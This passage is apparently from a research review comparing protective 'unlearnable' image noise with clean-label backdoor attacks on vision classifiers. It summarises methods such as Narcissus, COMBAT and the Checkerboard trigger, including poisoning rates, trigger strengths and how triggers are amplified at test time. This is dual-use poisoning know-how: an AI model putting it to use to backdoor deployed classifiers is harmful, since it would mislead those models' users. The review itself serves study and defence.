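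Their attacker has images of only the target class. For CIFAR-10, they trained the surrogate on a public dataset with different classes and then briefly on the target class. They give the example of face recognition, where each user supplies their own photographs and has no access to anyone else's. Someone protecting their own photographs is in the same position.

#### Inward-pointing noise

Ordinary adversarial noise pushes a picture of a bird outwards, across the boundary with another class. Where that boundary lies depends on the other classes and the particular model. The Narcissus pattern makes the surrogate more confident that each bird is a bird, and Zeng and colleagues call such noise "inward-pointing". They argue that the inward direction depends mainly on where the bird images cluster, so a pattern computed on one model should work on another. They tested all nine pairings of three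 architectures as surrogate and final model, and the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%.

The main results below exclude test images that already belong to the target class.

| Dataset | Images perturbed | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy without the attack | Clean accuracy with the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 95.59% | 95.20% | 97.36% |
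| PubFig (faces, 83 people) | 3 | 0.024% | 93.64% | 93.28% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 | 0.05% | 64.82% | 64.65% | 85.81% |

On CIFAR-10, the 25 images are 0.5% of the target class. With the same number of images, Turner's attack succeeded 3.21% of the time.

These rates depend on amplifying the trigger at test time. The training images carry the pattern at no more than 16/255, because somebody may inspect them, and the attacker then triples it to 48/255 in the test images. Zeng and colleagues argue that test images get less scrutiny because they arrive one at a time and often need an immediate answer, as in a self-driving car. Amplifying the trigger also makes up for a weak association, as doubling the noise did in the toy model.

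Error-minimising noise needed a poisoning rate of about 80% to work well as a trigger, but Huang and Ma's group tested it at a strength of 8/255. The difference in strength probably explains only part of the gap. When Zeng and colleagues limited their pattern to 2/255 during training, poisoning 25 images still gave a success rate of about 31%. Even tripled to 6/255, that pattern would be weaker than the error-minimising noise.

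A later comparison, however, found much lower success rates for Narcissus. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 images at 10/255. It succeeded 0.53% of the time, or 0.97% with the trigger enlarged by half. With 500 images and what they describe as its published settings, it reached 50.1%, about half the original rate with twenty times as many images. The target class was aeroplanes instead of birds, and Yang's group was comparing Narcissus with its own attack. Neither fact obviously explains so large a drop, so the 97% may depend heavily on the set-up.

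#### How much the surrogate should know

Zeng and colleagues also varied how long they trained the surrogate on the target class. With 1,000 update steps for the trigger, success was 85.88% with no such training, 97.36% after five rounds and 83.80% after fifteen. Their explanation is that fine-tuning the surrogate and optimising the trigger both lower the same loss, so a surrogate that already fits the target class almost perfectly leaves little loss for the trigger to reduce.

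This fits the reason suggested earlier for training Huang and Ma's surrogate only in short bursts, but the evidence is mixed. With 150 update steps instead of 1,000, the order reversed, and fifteen rounds gave 90.51% while five gave 77.17%.

### Noise that already fools a clean model

A pattern that looks like evidence for a class may change the output of even a clean (unpoisoned) model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, classify triggers by this effect. A positive trigger lowers a clean model's loss on the target label, a negative trigger raises it, and a neutral trigger does not change the model's prediction. The corner patch in *BadNets* is neutral, because adding a checkered square to an image of a dog does not make a clean model classify it as a cat.

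Their attack, PPT, uses positive triggers and computes a separate one for each image on a fixed model trained on clean data. In the clean-label version, the label in the calculation is the image's true one. The noise therefore solves

minimise over δ: L(f_θ*(x + δ), y),

which is the inner problem of sample-wise error-minimising noise with a trained surrogate in place of a learning one. At test time the attacker picks any target label and computes fresh noise for the new picture.

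Huang, Li and colleagues also tested the noise on a clean model to distinguish the backdoor's effect from ordinary adversarial effects. They used the dirty-label version of PPT, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and noise of at most 8/255.

| Surrogate used to compute the noise | Success on a clean model | Success on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% |
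| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by 34 points on average, so the models learned something from the perturbed images. But the noise often worked even without poisoning.

For the clean-label version, which is closer to protective noise, the gain is probably smaller. With 10% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, attack success was 92.22% and clean accuracy was 93.92%, compared with 94.32% for a clean model. The surrogate and final model were both PreResNet18s, and attack success with that pairing was already 75.52% on a clean model, which leaves about 17 points attributable to poisoning. The true gain may well be lower, because the clean-label attack allowed stronger noise, of nearly 13/255, which should fool a clean model more often.

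The clean-label attack was much weaker on datasets with more classes, at 39.83% on German traffic signs and 24.01% on Tiny-ImageNet. Sample-wise noise that lowers the loss on the true label can therefore steer a model's predictions at test time, but much of that control may not come from a backdoor. The noise was also generated with a fully trained surrogate, so it may differ from the noise that Huang and Ma's alternating procedure produces.

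Narcissus raises the same concern, particularly at three times its training strength. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but their results table does not name the trigger used. Yang's re-run provides indirect evidence against the concern at lower strengths. At 15/255, the pattern succeeded only 0.97% of the time on a lightly poisoned model, and that rate should have been higher if the pattern fooled clean models.

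### COMBAT and the min-min procedure

A fixed surrogate is used in place of a model that does not exist yet. The best trigger depends on the model that will learn it, which in turn depends on the trigger. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this circularity by alternating between training the trigger and training the surrogate, a method also used to make error-minimising noise.

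Their trigger comes from a generator, a network that takes an image x and returns a perturbed version G(x). They also use a second classifier h, trained only on clean data. The procedure alternates between two steps:

- Hold the surrogate still and adjust G to minimise, over training images from every class, L(f_θ(G(x)), t) + a penalty on the size of the noise + a weighted term L(h(G(x)), y).
- Hold G still and train the surrogate on the clean images with their own labels, together with perturbed images of the target class labelled t.

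For an image of the target class, error-minimising noise minimises L(f_θ(G(x)), t), and both steps of COMBAT lower the same loss. With respect to this term, COMBAT is an alternating min-min procedure. The two methods differ outside this term, and each difference makes COMBAT's perturbation more useful as a trigger.

The generator step includes images from other classes. It adds noise to an image of a frog, for example, and rewards the generator if the surrogate classifies the result as an aeroplane, which is what the attacker wants at test time. The objective for error-minimising noise has no such term. It rewards "aeroplane" noise only for making aeroplanes easy to label, which may be one reason why Huang and Ma's group found this noise such an inefficient trigger.

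COMBAT's surrogate also trains on clean images, so it has to learn to recognise their content. The generator therefore has to find noise that a model will learn even when it can classify the image without it. The surrogate for fully protected data trains only on images that carry the noise, so it never has to classify an image without it.

The term with h penalises noise that stops the clean classifier from recognising the frog, which keeps the trigger from becoming a general-purpose adversarial attack. Huynh and colleagues found that without this term the generator tended to make noise that fooled even unpoisoned models. In the terms that PPT introduced, COMBAT aims for a neutral trigger, whereas PPT deliberately uses a positive one.

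Finally, the generator can make noise for an image it has never seen, whereas sample-wise error-minimising noise comes with no rule for new images.

With noise limited to 10/255 and a poisoning rate of 5%, COMBAT reached an attack success rate of 97.73% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.58%, compared with 94.77% without the attack. The attack success rate was 83.78% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 99.84% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that Huynh's group sorted into eight classes by attributes such as smiling.

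The 5% rate amounts to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, or half of the target class. When Yang and colleagues re-ran COMBAT, it succeeded 6.08% of the time with 20 images and 92.18% with 500 images and its published settings. Training the surrogate alongside the trigger therefore doesn't remove the need to poison a sizeable share of the class. Huynh and colleagues report that alternating between the two beats a fixed surrogate when the trigger is small, which suggests that alternation matters most when the noise has to be hard to see.

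### Why error-maximising noise serves both purposes

Error-maximising noise reverses the goal:

maximise over δ: L(f_θ*(x + δ), y), with every pixel of δ inside the budget.

Turner and colleagues used adversarial noise to make their corner-pattern backdoor work. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues added it to training data to lower the accuracy of models trained on that data. Huang, Li and colleagues cite both works as new uses of a technique that researchers had developed to fool trained models.

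Turner and colleagues would not have predicted the second use, since they wrote in 2019 that attacks on accuracy tend to work only on simpler models. Their reason was that a more expressive model can memorise the bad examples without getting worse on clean data. This assumes a limited number of bad examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset, so it does not apply when every image is perturbed.

One tool serves both purposes partly because of how training responds to errors. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. An image with p = 0.99 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.01. If adversarial noise lowers p to 0.2, the magnitude rises to 0.8, eighty times as large. Error-minimising noise keeps the gradient near zero. Error-maximising noise makes it large,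 and the model then changes to fit whatever else in the image predicts the label.

The perturbation found depends on the rest of the data. Huang and Li's group cite work by Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial perturbations to patterns that predict labels well but mean nothing to people. On this account, noise that makes a model classify a bird as a frog adds real evidence for "frog", while the picture is still labelled "bird".

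If every bird image carries such noise, a model can fit the labels by learning that frog-like patterns mean "bird", and it will then make mistakes on clean images. In one of Turner's experiments, only 75 of 5,000 bird images carry it, so that rule does not fit the clean frogs or the other birds. The 75 images remain hard to classify, and the corner pattern is their easiest shared feature to learn. Neither group isolated this mechanism directly, but it fits both results.

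Turner's other method weakened the content more visibly, using a generative model to blend a bird partway towards an image of another class. The blend was slight enough that a person would still see a bird. The attacker then added the corner pattern as before. The noise is therefore one way to make the content ambiguous, and the backdoor depends on that ambiguity.

#### An apparent contradiction about negative triggers

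Huang, Li and colleagues found that negative triggers, which raise the loss on the target label, don't work. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and false labels on the poisoned images, these triggers succeeded 0.01% of the time, while positive triggers and the *BadNets* patch both succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet Huang and Ma's group found that class-wise error-maximising noise was the best trigger they tested, with more than 75% success at a poisoning rate of 20%.

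The 2024 experiment used negative triggers specific to each image, which pushed the image away from the target class and gave the model no fixed pattern to learn. The 2021 experiment used one repeated noise pattern per class, which a model can learn as a sign of "bird" even if the noise first made birds harder to recognise. The poisoning rates also differed by a factor of twenty. Given these differences, the results are compatible.

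### Patterns made without optimisation

Some protective noise, such as AR's textures and OPS's recoloured pixels, needs no surrogate model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues' synthetic noise doesn't need one either. It consists of random values, spread over small patches of neighbouring pixels, that a linear classifier can sort by class.

Backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels have been harder to build without optimisation. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* says effective clean-label attacks typically need elaborate optimisation, detailed knowledge of the model or surrogate data. Barni's stripes needed none of these, but they were added to at least a fifth of the target class.

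In May 2026, Yang and colleagues presented a trigger that needs only a formula and a small number of images. They asked which faint pattern would differ most from the ordinary variation among photographs. Adding a pattern δ at strength a to every image shifts the average image by aδ and leaves the spread unchanged. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together across natural images, a standard measure of how far apart the clean and perturbed groups lie is

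separability = (a²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

This measure is large when δ lies in a direction in which photographs rarely vary. Yang and colleagues did not estimate Σ from data. They assumed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and limited themselves to changes in brightness. Writing g for a pattern with values between −1 and +1, the problem becomes

maximise λ · (sum over neighbouring pixels i and j of (g_i − g_j)²) + β · (sum over all pixels of g_i²),

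where λ and β are positive constants. No neighbouring pair can add more than 4 to the first sum, and a pair does so only if one pixel is +1 and the other −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every horizontal and vertical pair at once. It also makes the second sum as large as possible. The checkerboard and its negative are therefore the only solutions, whatever the values of λ and β.

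On CIFAR-10, adding this pattern at 10/255 to 20 aeroplane images (0.4% of the class) gave an attack success rate of 95.72%, and adding it to only one image gave 74.41%. With 20 perturbed images, clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for a model trained on clean data. A clean model classified at most 5.20% of images with the pattern as the target class, so the pattern was not simply acting as an adversarial example.

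The attack requires perturbing more images when the images are larger. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, Yang's group perturbed 520 images, 40% of the target class, at 16/255 and reached a success rate of 83.76%. A Vision Transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was also harder to attack, and perturbing 20 images gave a success rate of 35.77%.

The formula explains less of this success than it appears to. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, each pattern was added to 20 images at the same strength.

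| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.15% |
| Separability optimised on real images, any colours | 10.23% |
| Separability optimised on real images, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The pattern that could use any colours was less constrained in maximising separability than the brightness-only pattern, but it succeeded about a ninth as often. Horizontal and vertical stripes score equally in the theory for square images but differ by 26 points in practice. A pattern evidently has to be easy for the network to learn as well as statistically unusual. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not establish which pattern a trained model will learn best.

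Checkerboard's advantage over other attacks is largest when the attacker controls very few images. On CIFAR-10, with 500 perturbed images and each method's published settings, Checkerboard reached 100%, compared with 92.5% for Barni's stripes and 93.1% for GenBound, which combines adversarial noise and a shortcut in one trigger.

When Yang's group trained with the checkerboard at 4/255, it succeeded 37.47% of the time in testing at that strength and 95.92% of the time at 10/255. A model can therefore learn an association with a faint pattern covering the whole image that is largely undetected when tested at the training strength. This may also have happened with error-minimising noise.

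The checkerboard also worked on three networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the poisoned hundred-class subset, with success rates of 79% to 85%. Pretraining probably interferes less with a backdoor than with error-minimising noise, because a backdoor doesn't depend on the model failing to learn the content. The evidence is limited, since the networks had already seen all of these classes during pretraining.

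The checkerboard works as a trigger, but an image owner couldn't simply use it as protective noise for ten classes, because each class needs its own pattern and the checkerboard has only two versions. Random noise failed as a trigger on 20 images, but it protected data when Huang and Ma's group put a different random pattern on each class.

In the table below, shares are for CIFAR-10 where the method's authors gave one.

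| Method | Objective | Surrogate | Share perturbed | Reuse at test time | Intended clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | Lower the loss on the correct label, for every class | Learns alongside the noise | Ideally all data, or a whole class | None intended | Low |
| Narcissus | Lower the loss on the target label, using target-class images | Trained, then fixed | 0.05% of the set | Same pattern, tripled | Normal |
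| PPT, clean-label version | Lower the loss on each image's correct label | Trained on clean data, then fixed | 10% of the set | Fresh noise for any chosen target | Normal |
| COMBAT | Lower the loss on the target label, using all classes, while a clean model stays correct | Learns alongside the generator | 5% of the set | Generator makes noise for each new image | Normal |
| Error-maximising noise as protection | Raise the loss on the correct label | Trained, then fixed | Ideally all data | None intended | Low |
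| Error-maximising noise with a corner pattern | Raise the loss on the correct label, then add the pattern | Trained, then fixed | 0.15% of the set with 75 images | Corner pattern only | Normal |
| Synthetic, AR and one-pixel noise | Give each class an easily learned mark | None | Ideally all data | None intended | Low |
| Checkerboard | Stand out from natural variation in images | None | 0.04% of the set | Same pattern, sometimes enlarged | Normal |

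## What measurements of data and networks show

Protective noise and backdoor triggers can come from similar calculations, but a network may learn them differently. Researchers have compared them by examining the noise itself, how quickly networks learn it, and the internal structure of the trained networks. These measurements can reveal similarities between the two kinds of perturbation, but only a trigger test, which adds the noise to new images, can show whether a model will then output an attacker's chosen class.

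### Linear separability

For each class, a linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the class with the highest total. Patterns are linearly separable if a linear classifier can classify all of them correctly. Yu and colleagues took only the noise from four protection methods and labelled each image's noise with that image's class. They then trained two simple models on the noise and measured their accuracy on the same data.

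| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |
| Error-maximising noise | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial noise that lowers the loss on a wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| DeepConfuse (noise from a generator network) | 100% | 100% |
| NTGA (noise from a mathematical approximation of training) | 100% | 100% |

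The perturbations within a class must have something in common, because the linear model could not have reached perfect training accuracy on them by memorising each one. It has only about 3,000 weights per class, too few to sort 50,000 unrelated patterns, and it reached only 49.9% on clean images.

Huang and Ma's group thought sample-wise noise had no explicit correlation with the label. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) tested the sample-wise and class-wise forms of error-minimising noise separately. A linear model sorted both perfectly by class, so sample-wise noise does carry a signal that all the images of a class share.

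An attacker might be able to extract that signal. If a linear classifier assigns every ship perturbation to "ship", it also assigns their average to "ship", because its score for the average is the average of its scores. Someone could then add that average to any image. But the average may be very faint, and a deep network trained on noise and images together may not respond to it. Adding it to test images at several strengths would be a simple way to test whether sample-wise noise can act as a trigger.

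Yu and colleagues also tested whether separable noise is enough to protect data. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around it and enlarged each value into a block of 8 × 8 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% clean accuracy, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. They conclude that linear separability is sufficient for protection, but their follow-up suggests that the noise also has to survive the changes that ordinary training makes to images. Without the enlargement into blocks, the noise was still separable, yet clean accuracy stayed high when training included random cropping and flipping.

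Yu's group did not run the separability test on backdoor triggers. The result would have meant little, because a fixed trigger is as easy to pick out as class-wise noise, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out is trivially separable as long as no two classes have the same pattern. Yu's group also gives a practical reason why protective noise, unlike a typical trigger, often varies from image to image. If all images carried the same pattern, a trainer who learned it from one leaked image could remove it from the rest. This difference matters less than it sounds, because the group's separability result shows that perturbations that vary between images still share a signal.

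#### A counterexample

Linear separability isn't necessary for protection either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear model could fit only 39.58% of AR noise, the sliding-window texture, compared with 53.88% of clean images, so the noise is less linearly separable than the images. A ResNet-18 trained on images with AR noise still reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean images.

A small two-layer convolutional network can tell the AR classes apart, so Sandoval-Segura's group suggest that effective noise is simple but not necessarily linearly separable. Simplicity then depends on the network, because a convolutional network detects local patterns anywhere in the image, which suits AR noise, while a linear model needs patterns at fixed positions.

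AR noise fails the linear test but was the most reliable of the four perturbations in Kim and Sandoval-Segura's tests, so noise that fails the linear test can still dominate a model's predictions.

### What the network learns about the images

A backdoored model classifies clean images correctly, so it must have learned their content. A model trained on fully protected data usually misclassifies clean images, but its earlier layers might still have learned useful features that the last layer doesn't use.

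Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked this by freezing every layer except the last and retraining that layer on 5,000 clean images. Even a ResNet-18 with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy, so only accuracy above that level is evidence of learning. They repeated the procedure with the weights from every epoch and reported the best result.

| Noise in the training data | Clean accuracy with the original last layer | Best clean accuracy with a new last layer |
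|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 7.96% | 69.99% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| AR | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 57.12% |
| OPS (one pixel) | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49% | 34.09% |

With adversarial noise, the network learned a good deal about the images even though it classified almost none of them correctly. With class-wise error-minimising noise, the network's features were slightly worse than random ones. In the toy model, a weight of zero on content can mean either that the content features are missing or that the last layer doesn't use them.

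Random noise left the network with features nearly as good as those learned under error-maximising noise, but in Huang and Ma's experiment it was about as poor a trigger as error-minimising noise. This result undermines the explanation that error-maximising noise was the better trigger because the network kept learning content while relying on the noise, as a backdoored network does.

### Speed of learning

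Networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Studies of both kinds of poisoning have used this tendency, but they compared different things. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura's group trained networks on protected datasets and recorded the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary.

When the loss fell sooner, clean accuracy peaked lower during training. The peak matters because a trainer can stop early, before the network learns to depend on the noise. One kind of noise was seven times less effective if training stopped at the eighth epoch. Patterns made of 4 or 16 plain regions kept the peak particularly low, while low-frequency patterns worked less well overall.

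*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), by Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu and colleagues, examined the order in which a network learns the images in a dataset. Its method aims to train a clean model directly on poisoned data and relies on the network fitting backdoored images early. An older study had found that networks are more accurate on clean images early in training. Li and colleagues reply that this study covered only simple *BadNets* attacks, so the order may depend on the trigger.

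Sandoval-Segura's group compared one kind of noise with another, and Li and Lyu's group compared poisoned images with clean ones. Both results are consistent with networks learning easy patterns before difficult content. They don't show that a pattern networks learn quickly from fully protected data will also make a good trigger when protected and clean data are mixed.

Huang and Ma's results suggest that noise that networks learn faster often won't be the better trigger. On fully protected data, clean accuracy peaked much lower with class-wise error-minimising noise than with error-maximising noise. The lower peak may mean that networks learn the error-minimising noise faster, but that noise was the worse trigger in mixtures with clean images.

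The labels may also affect how quickly a network fits the images. It can fit a falsely labelled image only by using the trigger or memorising the image, whereas it can fit a correctly labelled protected image from its content. A proper comparison would require tracking the loss on protected and clean images separately while training on a mixture.

### Loops in the trained network

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, applied one method of analysis to networks trained on unlearnable data and to backdoored networks. The method, called persistent homology, looks for groups of neurons that respond together:

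1. Show the network many images and record how strongly each neuron responds to each image.
2. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their responses. Neurons that respond to the same images are close together.
3. Connect all pairs of neurons whose distance is below a threshold, and raise the threshold gradually. Loops of connected neurons appear and later fill in.
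4. Record the threshold at which each loop appears and the one at which it disappears. The difference is the loop's persistence.

Dolatabadi and colleagues interpret persistent loops as signs of a shortcut, an unusually direct route from the input to the output. They trained 70 networks on each of six unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and 70 on the clean version. They then calculated how much each network's whole set of loops differed from that of a network trained on the clean data.

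| Training data | Average persistence, ResNet-18 | Average persistence, DenseNet-121 | Distance from a clean network, ResNet-18 | Distance from a clean network, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0219 | 0.0270 | 0.44 | 1.98 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.0284 | 0.0238 | 0.61 | 2.16 |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 0.0310 | 0.0251 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| NTGA | 0.0332 | 0.0251 | 0.97 | 3.11 |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.0439 | 0.0241 | 1.02 | 2.61 |
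| Error-minimising noise made to resist adversarial training | 0.0380 | 0.0289 | 1.10 | 4.69 |
| AR | 0.0386 | 0.0296 | 1.31 | 4.75 |

In both architectures, the loops differed from those in a clean network. Every kind of protective noise increased their average persistence in ResNet-18, and the differences were statistically significant. In DenseNet-121, four of the six kinds reduced it.

For backdoors, they trained 70 ResNet-18s on each of eight attacks and averaged only the five most persistent loops in each network. The average was 0.099 for clean networks and between 0.108 and 0.195 for backdoored ones. Turner's label-consistent attack had the highest average, and WaNet, which warps images slightly instead of adding a pattern, had the lowest. WaNet's average was only 0.009 above the clean one, much less than the standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.036 among networks trained on the same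 data.

The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because one averages all the loops and the other only the top five. A higher value also isn't specific to poisoning, since Dolatabadi's group found the same increase in networks that used a person's gender to predict features such as blonde hair, compared with networks trained not to. The study therefore supports the view that backdoors, protective noise and ordinary bias all involve shortcuts, at least in ResNet-18. It doesn't show that they involve the same shortcut or that one perturbation could activate a shortcut learned from another.

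Part of the analysis suggests that unlearnable data and backdoors affect networks differently. When Dolatabadi and colleagues passed a clean image through a normal ResNet-18, they could still see traces of it in the intermediate layers, but they could not in networks trained on unlearnable data. A backdoored network would fail to classify clean images if it blocked them in this way.

Retraining the last layer gave similar evidence. The clean networks reached 86.51% accuracy, and those trained on unlearnable data reached between 27.58% (AR) and 57.96% (adversarial noise). The AR figure is far below the 58.73% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported, probably because they picked the best epoch. They had noticed that a network trained with AR noise learns useful features at first and then gradually loses them.

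### Catastrophic overfitting and "trigger overfitting"

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a closer connection. They group backdoors, unlearnable data and catastrophic overfitting as "trigger overfitting", in which a model relies too heavily on a trigger-like feature and processes it along a separate pathway.

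Fast adversarial training tries to make a network robust by adding adversarial noise to its training images, and saves time by computing that noise in a single step. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to handle single-step noise but loses its robustness to noise computed in several steps. One of Zhao's networks ended up correctly classifying 76.62% of images with single-step noise and 0% of images with ten-step noise.

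If this network treats the single-step noise as a trigger, noise for images of the same class should have something in common. Zhao and colleagues averaged the noise over each class during training and penalized noise close to that average. Overfitting no longer occurred, and final accuracy under ten-step noise was 33.99%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the effect disappeared.

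This result still isn't conclusive, because the penalty makes the noise more varied, which could help even if the noise contained no trigger. Zhao's group also found that single-step noise was less alike within a class than multi-step noise, even though multi-step noise doesn't cause this kind of overfitting. That counts against the idea of a shared trigger, but they reply that the network's predictions on single-step noise were much more uniform.

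Fine-tuning on clean images is a common way to repair backdoored networks. After one epoch of this fine-tuning, the networks recovered from catastrophic overfitting, but the overfitting tended to return when fast adversarial training resumed.

They attribute the remaining differences mainly to the strength of the trigger. In their view, catastrophic overfitting leaves clean accuracy fairly high because its trigger is weak, while the stronger noise in unlearnable data destroys clean accuracy. But strength can't explain why backdoored models remain accurate. The bright patches in *BadNets* are much stronger than protective noise, yet they barely affect clean accuracy because only some of the images carry them. Turner's corner pattern made a class unlearnable once every image in that class carried it, so the share of images perturbed matters at least as much as the strength of the perturbation.

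#### The weight-outlier test

Zhao and colleagues noticed that networks with catastrophic overfitting have some unusually large weights, which they suspect form the separate pathway. They designed a penalty for these outliers. For a weight w in a layer whose average weight, ignoring signs, is m, the penalty is roughly

exp(|w − m| / m − 10) · |w − m|.

A weight that differs from the average by 5 times m incurs almost no penalty, because the exponential factor is about 0.007. At 12 times m the factor is about 7.4, a thousand times larger. The penalty therefore has little effect on most weights but moves the extreme ones closer to the average. It prevented catastrophic overfitting in all three runs.

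They then trained ResNet-18s with the same penalty on CIFAR-10 images carrying class-wise noise from Huang and Ma's method. If networks also learn protective noise through outlier weights, the penalty should restore clean accuracy.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | With the weight penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
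| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

The penalty worked as well as adversarial training at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, and added almost nothing to the training time. At 8/255, it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Adversarial training still reached 86.32% accuracy at that budget, so the images were still learnable.

Zhao and colleagues explain that larger perturbations let a network link the noise to the label directly, without unusual weights. With no limit on the perturbation, the images effectively become a different dataset, which a network can learn with ordinary weights. They add that class-wise noise can come to resemble the features of a class, which also lets a network learn it with ordinary weights.

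This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim of a single mechanism. Most of the experiments on protective noise used a budget of 8/255, at which outlier weights evidently aren't needed. The success at lower budgets doesn't prove that they are needed there, because a penalty on weights may make faint noise harder to learn in other ways. The test also used only protective noise, so it doesn't show whether backdoors such as *BadNets* depend on outlier weights. "Trigger overfitting" reasonably describes what all three kinds of model do, but the evidence that they do it in the same way is much weaker.

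Sample-wise and class-wise protective noise behave differently. When Zhao's group added random noise to images protected with sample-wise noise, clean accuracy rose from 13.58% to 94.22%. They treat class-wise noise as the harder case. Sample-wise noise may be linearly separable in isolation, but a network evidently has difficulty detecting it after a little random noise is added.

### Triggers and natural features

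Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. If a trigger is a kind of shortcut, it may therefore be impossible to say in general which shortcuts are triggers.

Khaddaj's group support this with two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so a method that flags these images would also have to flag rare natural features. In the second, they left the training set unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture still tends to make a model trained on ImageNet classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite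 earlier work in which deer antlers had the same effect on CIFAR-10 models.

Defences avoid the problem by assuming something about the attack, for example that the trigger is small, that poisoned images look different inside the network, or that they make the model less accurate on clean images. Each assumption fails for some attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as the change in a model's output, on images that have the feature, when the training set gains one more example of it:

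strength at k examples = output after training on k + 1 examples − output after training on k examples.

To estimate this for a small red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10 images, researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and grouped them by the number of poisoned images in each model's half.

This definition helps explain Huang and Ma's trigger test, which also recorded how a pattern's effect grew with the number of images carrying it. The first images with error-maximising noise each had a large effect. Error-minimising noise is a weak feature in a dataset with plenty of clean images, even though a model relies on it when every image carries it. The strength of protective noise therefore depends on both the noise and the dataset, and can't be determined by measuring the noise alone.

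#### Other patterns that activate a backdoor

A backdoor may also respond to patterns that nobody put in the training data. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of dirty-label backdoor in pretrained networks. They averaged a network's internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference as the direction in which the trigger shifts them. For each new image, they searched for a change of at most 32/255 that moved its features in that direction and made the target class more likely.

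On CIFAR-10, these new patterns succeeded on 92% to 100% of images with a ResNet-18. They also worked after attempts to repair the network. One defence cut the original triggers' success rate to between 7% and 10%, roughly chance level, but newly computed patterns still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

Some of this success may not depend on the backdoor. Each pattern is specific to one image and one network, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and a budget of 32/255 is four times the usual limit for protective noise. On networks with a *BadNets* backdoor, an attack that aimed for the target class without using the backdoor's direction succeeded 98.18% of the time at 8/255. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show that a pattern uses the backdoor, so they add the search along the backdoor's direction. But their baseline on clean networks used the original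 triggers, and a clean network can be unaffected by a fixed patch and still be vulnerable to noise computed for that network.

If the finding holds up, an attacker might not need the owner's exact noise to exploit a model trained on protected photographs, because any pattern that moves the network's features in the same direction could work. This would matter most for sample-wise noise, where an attacker has no single pattern to copy. The same method could test this by finding the direction in which the protective noise moves a trained network's features, searching for new patterns that move them the same way, and comparing their success with that of equally strong patterns computed for a clean network.

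## Whether defences against one work against the other

If protective noise and backdoor triggers work in the same way, a defence that stops one should often stop the other. The reverse inference is weaker, because a defence might stop both because both are faint, even if models learn them differently. Trials also define success differently for the two. A defence against unlearnable examples succeeds if a model trained on protected images reaches high clean accuracy, while a defence against backdoors succeeds if the attack success rate falls and clean accuracy stays high.

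### Adversarial training

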